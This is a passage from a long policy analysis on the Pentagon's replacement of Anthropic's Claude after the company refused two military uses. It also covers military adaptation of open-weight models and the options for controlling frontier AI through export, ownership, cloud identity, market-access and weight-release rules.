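Replacing Claude took longer than Hegseth's remark about other vendors suggested. American forces reportedly used Claude in strikes on Iran the weekend after Trump's order, according to ACS, Australia's professional association for computing. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to start moving those operations to other products (Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026)). In June the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

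On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's technology, said about 90 percent of the classified work had moved. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported in early October that the department had stopped using Anthropic's tools. That was about seven months after Trump's order and nearly five weeks after the 180-day deadline.

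Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* says that engineers can swap one model for another on a classified network in minutes, but retraining users takes much longer. New suppliers also need security approval, and the government had taken 18 months to vet Anthropic for its top-secret clearance. The Pentagon kept using Claude while it prepared the replacements, so military operations did not have to wait.

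*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports Michael's claim that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok much faster. Michael had negotiated with Anthropic and written the memorandum justifying its exclusion, so he had a reason to praise the replacements. Comparing a newer model with an older one also does not show what users would have thought of Anthropic's latest release. The article also quotes an official who said they could do four hours of government work in 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official mainly blamed the military's unclassified platform for lacking AI agents and software connections, so this is not a fair comparison of models either.

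The Pentagon would probably have brought in the other companies eventually, but the refusal seems to have sped this up. Those companies were already in the pilot programme, and Michael said that relying on a single model was a mistake, with or without a dispute.

Smaller companies benefited too. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) reports that Smack Technologies, a startup with 19 employees, and EdgeRunner AI received a surge of meeting requests and approaches about contracts, and heard from investors who had previously ignored them. The requests and approaches show that the Pentagon was looking widely for suppliers, but interest from generals and investors does not guarantee contracts.

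### What the replacements agreed to

OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. According to Scientific American, OpenAI first accepted the department's terms, then added limits on surveillance after a public backlash. Employees of OpenAI and Google had also published an open letter supporting Anthropic's two limits and urging their companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands (Forecast International's *Defense Tech Enters a New Era* (2026)). Anthropic's refusal may therefore have influenced a competitor's contract, although Anthropic lost the work.

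A limit inside an "all lawful uses" contract is likely to be weaker than the one Anthropic wanted, since the department can insist that it forbid only what the law already forbids. Anthropic's bans would have applied even where the law did not prohibit a use. However, the company could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used Claude, so moving to other suppliers freed the department only from a contractual promise.

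It is not publicly known whether any replacement model has carried out mass surveillance of Americans or controlled an autonomous weapon, so the leakage rate for these two uses, which Anthropic refused, is unknown. The department may have wanted the freedom to use AI in these ways without having immediate plans to do so. The work known to have moved to other companies, such as analysing intelligence, was work Anthropic was willing to keep doing. The leakage rate for that work was close to 100 percent because the government excluded the company entirely.

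### The trade-off between competence and control

In *The competence–control trade-off in military AI innovation*, political scientists Johansen and Kruck (2025) argue that governments struggle with suppliers like these because they want contractors to be both highly skilled and under their control, but cannot have as much of both as they would like. Skilled companies know more than the officials who supervise them, so they are harder to direct. Strict rules make them easier to direct but can slow their work or drive them away.

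In this theory, control means preventing both "shirking", when a contractor does less than it should, and "slippage", when it develops or uses technology in ways the state does not want. Private expertise becomes more valuable when technology changes quickly, and control becomes more urgent when competition with rival states is intense. The theory predicts a different approach to balancing competence and control for each combination of these conditions, and Johansen and Kruck find all four approaches in the history of American autonomous weapons.

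| Technological change | Rivalry between states | Expected approach | Period in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | Moderate | The state and companies develop technology together | 1990s |
| Strong | Moderate | Companies mostly regulate themselves | 2000s to mid-2010s |
| Moderate | Strong | The state builds its own capacity | Mid to late 2010s |
| Strong | Strong | Companies do the work under strict, binding rules | Early 2020s |

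Maven and the Anthropic dispute can both serve as tests of Johansen and Kruck's theory, though they discuss neither case. Google withdrew from Maven during the third period, when the theory predicts that the state will bring work in-house. The Pentagon created a Joint Artificial Intelligence Center in 2018, but Maven's work went to another contractor. This fits their finding that officials were disappointed by the effort to build state capacity, partly because private companies were better at attracting talent.

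The Anthropic dispute looks like the fourth approach, because the department insisted on a binding contract term and punished the company for rejecting it. Under the theory, a state that exerts this kind of control loses some competence, and there are signs that this happened. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and the California court noted that the government was still discussing using Anthropic's newer Mythos model in sensitive work after banning the company.

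Losing one company's models did the government limited harm because several other companies had models of similar quality. A government with such a choice can demand more control without losing much competence, whereas Johansen and Kruck mostly treat private experts as a group on which the state depends. Buying from several companies also gives a government some of the independence it would get from building its own systems. The value of σ in the leakage formula is therefore high for ordinary military uses of AI.

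Johansen and Kruck developed the theory to fit the history of one country over four periods, so its match with that history is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The theory also concentrates on companies that act against a state's wishes, whereas Anthropic tried to stop the state from doing something the company opposed, which raises the additional question of who should decide. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier the military depends on should not reserve control over lawful uses. Anthropic answered that existing law had not caught up with what AI makes possible.

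### Armed forces that build on published models

A company that publishes its model's weights can no longer effectively refuse military uses of that model. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from the army's Academy of Military Science, had used Meta's open-weight Llama model to build ChatBIT, a tool for processing military intelligence. They had adapted a 13-billion-parameter version with about 100,000 records of military dialogue, a tiny amount for AI training. Meta's licence banned military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce the ban.

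Within days Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama. Keeping the ban would mainly have restricted customers who obeyed the licence, while the Chinese researchers went on using the copy they had. The company's restriction could therefore have shifted military capability towards a rival state.

Chinese forces also have domestic models. Reuters reported in October 2025 that at least a dozen Chinese military tenders that year mentioned DeepSeek. The state-owned arms maker Norinco had shown a vehicle that used DeepSeek's technology and could carry out combat support on its own at 50 kilometres an hour. Tenders and demonstrations suggest what the military wants to buy, but they don't show how well the systems work or how many it uses.

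American contractors build on published models too. In 2025 EdgeRunner AI adapted OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b for military use, training it on 1.6 million records from military documents and websites. The company reported that the adapted model matched GPT-5 on most of the military tests the company had designed. A model with 20 billion parameters can run on a powerful laptop, so soldiers could use it without an internet connection.

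Open weights therefore limit what American laboratories could achieve by refusing together. If every leading laboratory refused military work, the Pentagon could still use Amazon Ergo, which was about six months behind the best closed models when it was released. It would, however, lose the suppliers' help with adapting and maintaining the model. A joint refusal would probably delay the work and make it worse for a time without ending it.

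### Refusals that no one replaced

The Google and Anthropic cases show that a military customer can replace a supplier that refuses, but not how often this happens. Even in a random sample, two replacements out of two would be weak evidence of a high rate, because the chance of seeing them would still be about 6 percent if only one refusal in four led to a replacement. The sample is also far from random, because quietly dropped projects go unreported and both cases involve the same project and the same customer, which has one of the largest budgets in the world.

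Other refusals had less clear results. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after the Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls. The Guardian also reported that the unit planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud. This suggests that the unit had found a replacement, but does not prove that the surveillance continued at the same scale.

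The clearest example of a refusal that stopped an attack came in September 2022, when Elon Musk turned down a Ukrainian request for Starlink coverage near Russian-occupied Crimea, which Ukraine wanted for a naval drone attack on Russia's fleet. The attack failed, and no other company had a comparable satellite network for Ukraine to use instead. Ukraine struck the fleet's base at Sevastopol with naval drones at the end of October, so the refusal did not stop such attacks for long.

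## Reasoning from past cases to rules for frontier AI

In July 2026 the Atlantic Council, whose researchers had mapped the spyware trade, published an article comparing that trade with AI. A group of governments added spyware to their shared export control list in 2013, but some countries never joined the group and others enforced the controls loosely, so vendors moved when one country tightened its rules. The Council thinks American controls on AI have the same weakness because they name particular companies and countries. A company named in the controls can buy through a subsidiary in Singapore or collect a model's answers through false accounts.

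Press commentators have extended the argument using the example of encryption. The United States restricted strong encryption for most of the 1990s, but foreign firms sold it anyway, and the government largely gave up in 2000. The commentators argue that controls on AI models must also fail because the models are software too.

To improve controls, the Council proposes that regulators cover the whole chain of subsidiaries, resellers and investors, and make them disclose their real owners. It also wants officials to track the executives and owners of restricted companies when they move to new ones. It would extend the Treasury's screening of American investment abroad, which mostly concerns semiconductors, to offensive AI. It says allies should adopt similar rules, because restrictions on Anthropic, OpenAI and Google alone "accomplish little" if Chinese laboratories can get around them.

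The Council overstates the evidence when it writes that vendors "simply relocate". FinFisher reportedly moved work because of a rule, but vendors more commonly opened a subsidiary to reach customers and left their engineers where they were. The Council's AI examples concern Chinese companies getting access to American models, not laboratories changing countries. They are good evidence that determined customers can get around a list of names, but weak evidence that controls drive development abroad.

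The encryption controls did not clearly fail either, since most of the general software that American companies could export freely had breakable encryption while the controls were in force. Supporters of AI controls also cite this history. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* counts cryptography among the technologies to which American agencies successfully adapted their export controls, though most of that adaptation consisted of relaxing them.

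### Three parts of a frontier model

A rule on frontier AI can restrict the online service that customers use, the model's weights, or the training run that produces them. These differ so much that no single past case is a good guide to all three.

| | Cost of copying | Capital to develop | Able suppliers | Buyers | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption software, 1990s | Almost nothing | Low | Hundreds | Companies and the public | Low once online |
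| Military contractors | High, since each job needs a person | Moderate | Hundreds | Mostly governments | High where armies count them |
| Spyware | Low, until someone fixes the flaws it uses | Moderate | 43 makers | Governments | Low |
| Frontier model: service | High, though distillation can imitate it | Very high | A few | Anyone with an account | High to the provider, low to officials |
| Frontier model: weights | Almost nothing | None for a user with a copy | Anyone with a copy | Anyone with a computer that can run it | Low once published |
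| Frontier model: training run | High, but falling every year | Very high | A few | The developer itself | High, because it needs a large data centre |

A hosted AI service resembles spyware in that the supplier can cut a customer off but may struggle to find out who the customer is, since resellers and subsidiaries can hide it. The Council's analogy fits hosted services best. However, spyware vendors sell to dozens of governments, while an AI company may have millions of accounts and cannot investigate each one.

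Published weights resemble encryption software such as PGP, since anyone can copy the file once one person posts it. But a good cipher from the 1990s remained good for years, while a copied model falls behind the best ones within months. The copied model keeps its dangerous abilities, but a government that has lost control of it can still restrict the next one.

Of the past cases, military contracting is the most similar to a training run, because both happen in places that officials can find and use resources they can count. But a security company can hire more guards within months, while a developer depends on physical capital, namely chips that few factories can make. On capital, the copper smelters in the carbon studies are a better guide, since their owners mostly kept them running where they were.

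The cost of reaching a given ability also falls quickly, and Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged that their proposals partly depended on training remaining expensive. They wrote that if millions of people could afford to build a dangerous model, governments might need to put more effort into regulating how people use models and defending against misuse. Controls on training are therefore most useful for delaying a new capability, and other measures are needed once the cost has fallen.

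### Controls on users and people

American export law can restrict a transaction even when the product is on no control list. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that under these "catch-all" controls, an exporter needs a licence to send any American product abroad if they know it will help somebody make missiles or nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Knowing includes being aware that this is highly probable, and an exporter who deliberately avoids the facts also counts as knowing. If the exporter has no suspicion, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can inform them that the transaction needs a licence, which is why its notice is called an "is-informed" letter.

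Other controls apply to people rather than products. American citizens, permanent residents and companies may not support such weapons programmes anywhere in the world, even if all the software is foreign or open source. In October 2022 BIS used this power to stop them from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. Two months later Congress allowed BIS to control Americans' support for any foreign military, security or intelligence service.

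Controls on people can stop transfers of skill that controls on companies miss. When Executive Outcomes closed, its veterans took their skills to other employers, but a restriction on a person still applies after a change of job. These controls also remain effective after a model's weights are public. BIS cannot recall the weights, but it could bar an American engineer from adapting them for a foreign army. CSET notes that American law generally cannot reach foreign people working abroad with foreign products, which would include most of the staff of a Chinese laboratory.

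The June 2026 letter to Anthropic applied to every foreign national in the world. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department had regularly used such letters more narrowly, to restrict chip sales to particular Chinese customers. Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds for the Anthropic letter: a power to set interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Neither had previously supported a worldwide restriction on access to a model.

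The main legal objection is that using a model may not be an export. The rule on foreigners inside the United States covers only the release of technology or source code, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user of Fable 5 gets answers without seeing the code or the weights. The government could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities from its answers. But giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the version a computer runs, does not count as an export under the rules, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

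A narrower rule could apply to the models' answers. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions, without trying to get past their safeguards. Each produced information that would probably fall under the controls on military technology in at least one category, although nobody built anything to check its accuracy. Just Security argues that the company running the model is then the exporter, and would be liable even if a user had tricked the model. But the company cannot easily comply, because the same answer may need no licence for a Canadian in Canada and be illegal to give to a Russian in Russia, and users can lie about their nationality and location.

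The letter's record covers only 19 days, and there is no evidence that any development moved. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Its lawyers explain in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* that it dropped the case when access returned. No court therefore decided whether access is an export. The restriction has ended, but the government has not renounced the power to impose one. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a control with technical criteria, so that all developers would know which abilities concern the government.

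### Ownership rules

The Entity List covers only the companies named on it, so a listed company can order through an unlisted subsidiary. The US Affiliates Rule was meant to prevent this. It requires exporters to find out who owns a customer and, if listed companies own at least 50 percent of it, to get the same licence they would need for a listed company. Officials therefore do not have to find and name each new subsidiary.

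The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published the rule on 30 September 2025 and suspended it about six weeks later for a year. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) links the extension to trade negotiations with Beijing. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that, on the day the extension took effect, China announced it would keep its export controls on 16 American organisations suspended for another two months.

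Six weeks is too short to show whether the rule works. The ownership test in the chip controls offers better evidence. It ended lawful chip purchases through subsidiaries abroad, and some of the work moved to rented chips, which the test did not cover.

The Atlantic Council suggests expanding the Affiliates Rule to cover AI services. The current rule would probably not have stopped OpenAI and Google from serving the Singaporean subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The list that names all three parent companies is the Pentagon's, and the rule does not extend that list to their subsidiaries. Officials would also have to establish that access to a model is an export.

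Exporters object to ownership rules because the rules require them to research companies whose owners may be hiding. A company can avoid these rules by keeping its stake at 49 percent or using a front company it does not formally own. The rule's suspension also points to a political weakness. A restriction that affects so many companies at once is valuable in trade talks, so a government is tempted to bargain it away.

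### Identity checks by cloud providers

Identity checks are meant to stop Chinese developers from renting the advanced chips they cannot buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley, explains that the older controls did not prevent this because BIS's opinions on remote access exempted rented computing power.

The rule of 19 November 2026 avoids the problem by controlling chip sales instead of rentals, which forces data centres to check who their customers are. Morrison Foerster explains that the licence requirement also applies if a data centre later takes on Chinese customers above the limit, even if the chips' current owner had no part in the original sale. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

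The limit might still allow plenty of computing for post-training an existing model, which is how Z.ai made GLM-5.3. At the hourly rate in the earlier cost example, 760 H100s would perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days, only about a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate for training DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The rule is too new to judge, but identity checks have a poor record in AI services. The fraudulent accounts that Anthropic linked to Alibaba suggest that a determined customer can supply false identities in bulk. Renting thousands of chips for months should be harder to disguise than opening an account because it involves large payments and long contracts.

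Congress has considered going further with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access directly. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that cloud providers should be required to verify their customers because controls on physical chips are not enough. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) warns that the bill could disrupt cloud companies, which have built their compliance around the assumption that renting is not an export. Supporters have also found a gap in the Senate version. According to IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, that version covers customers who rent bare machines but not the same customers when they train a model on a platform the provider manages.

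Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the Senate version of the *Remote Access Security Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025) in December 2025. The House passed its version on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), and Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) reported at the end of July that the bill was still moving through Congress. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

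The November rule depends on BIS's existing powers and is already in force. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January and could still change it.

### Conditions on market access

A government can also set conditions for selling a model in its territory, so a developer cannot escape them by moving. The developer must test the model and document the results or lose access to that market.

United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, by Tshilidzi Marwala, proposes that developers keep "governance passports", auditable records of how they trained, tested and monitored a model, as a condition of entering a market. Countries would also recognise one another's core safety standards, so a developer would not have to repeat the same work in each country. Marwala compares the idea to the standard shipping container and to the Basel Accords, which partly aligned banking rules.

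He expects developers to move to lenient countries if governments do not coordinate, but he does not name any developer that has moved. The European evidence on startups and large AI companies mostly suggests otherwise, although companies that withheld products also hurt customers in the strict market.

Marwala also worries about costs for small companies, since large ones can pay lawyers to deal with dozens of sets of rules. Mutual recognition would help with these costs, but not with model weights that people download from a site abroad, because distributing weights that way doesn't require permission to enter a market.

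The EU's AI Act is the leading example. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but a July 2026 amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

The United States may now have its own condition for market access. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) reports that the administration finalised a "voluntary framework" for frontier developers in early August without publishing it, and describes the framework as voluntary only in name. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that it is unclear which models the framework covers. If it applies only to American developers, foreign ones could sell competing models in the United States without meeting the same conditions, a gap that market access rules are supposed to close.

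### Agreements among supplier states

If every country that can supply a product restricts it, a customer refused in one cannot buy it from another. In practice, as in the Wassenaar Arrangement, governments share a list of products to control but make their own licensing decisions.

In the leakage formula, such an agreement lowers s, the unrestricted developers' share. How much this reduces leakage depends on how quickly the remaining unrestricted developers can expand. Suppose η is 0.5 and an agreement cuts s from 30 percent to 10 percent. If σ is 0.5, as might be the case for training frontier models, the leakage rate falls from 23 to 9 percent. If σ is 50, as it might be for copying published weights, the rate falls only from 97 to 91 percent. These values are invented, but they illustrate why an agreement on chips or training could reduce leakage much more than an agreement on the use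 of models that are already public.

Existing export control lists cover AI models poorly. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI explains that the lists can treat a model as software or as technology. Software specially designed or modified to develop, make or use a controlled product generally needs a licence, as does technology required to reach a controlled level of performance. A targeting model trained on a weapon maker's own data might meet these tests. A general-purpose model usually would not, because it has too many other uses. The lists also generally exempt anything in the public domain, which could include open-weight models.

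Controls on files are also hard to enforce. A model can cross a border without passing through customs, so investigators may need to audit a company's computers to discover that it has left. Some researchers may not realise they are exporters.

Brockmann proposes that governments state which uses of AI should trigger controls, such as use in fully autonomous weapons, and explain how they interpret the existing tests. They could also add specific products, such as facial recognition systems, to the shared lists. He does not suggest controlling all general-purpose models, which would seriously disrupt trade and development. Before listing the uses that trigger controls, governments would have to agree on which military uses of AI are too risky to export, which they have not done.

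Such agreements have a mixed record. The one on encryption soon weakened, and the one on spyware has lasted but lets governments apply it leniently. The biggest difficulty for frontier AI is China, which is not a Wassenaar member and whose companies publish the best open-weight models. Agreements on chips have better prospects because the United States and its allies control much of the equipment needed to make chips. No multilateral export control currently covers general-purpose AI models as such.

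### Release rules for open weights

A release rule would restrict when a developer may publish a model's weights. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that developers assess a model's dangers before release and not deploy it if they cannot reduce the severe ones. If the dangers were uncertain, the developer could limit who received the weights and monitor the model for a period such as 12 months before anyone classed it as safe.

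Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of their models once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work if they apply earlier, such as to the supply of chips, or later, such as to an American's help to a foreign military.

How long a release rule can delay misuse depends on the best available foreign model. Chinese open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so a Chinese company would probably publish an equally capable model before the end of a 12-month wait that applied only in the United States. The rule would then delay an American developer by a year but delay anyone who wanted to misuse such a model by much less. It would delay misuse for longer if American developers published the most capable weights or if China adopted a similar rule.

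Such rules have little track record. Meta's attempt to limit LLaMA to approved researchers failed within a week. Companies that keep their weights private have controlled access much better, but keeping them private is a business decision, and a competitor could decide to release its weights.

Government limits on model weights might also restrict speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, and argues that any licensing system should include First Amendment protections either way. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before publication. The encryption cases never settled whether even source code counts as speech. Weights are a harder case because nobody can read billions of numbers as an argument, whereas a programmer can read source code.

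BIS formally removed the entry for model weights from American export controls in November 2026. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights. American developers may therefore publish weights without an export licence, unless the government sends one of them a letter like the one it sent Anthropic.

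### The 2023 remedies for regulatory flight

Anderljung and colleagues mainly proposed regulating which models people in a country can use, and this is the only one of their remedies with a substantial track record. The EU has tried it with the AI Act, and its large market gives companies a strong reason to comply.

In a footnote, Anderljung and colleagues also mentioned an international body to set standards. Organisations such as ISO already write technical standards for AI, but developers can ignore them unless a government or customer insists on them. Another idea was trade agreements that would favour AI products meeting safety standards. Governments do not appear to have tried this, and negotiators in the 2026 talks between the United States and China used export controls as concessions instead.

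Their last proposal was for leading countries to subsidise AI in developing countries in return for help in preventing its spread, as governments have done with nuclear technology. The cancelled Diffusion Rule came closest to this, since it would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to chips, but it offered no subsidies. The United States now requires licences for chips sent to Brazil and parts of Southeast Asia. It could use them to offer a similar bargain, with easier access to chips for governments that agree to inspect their data centres.
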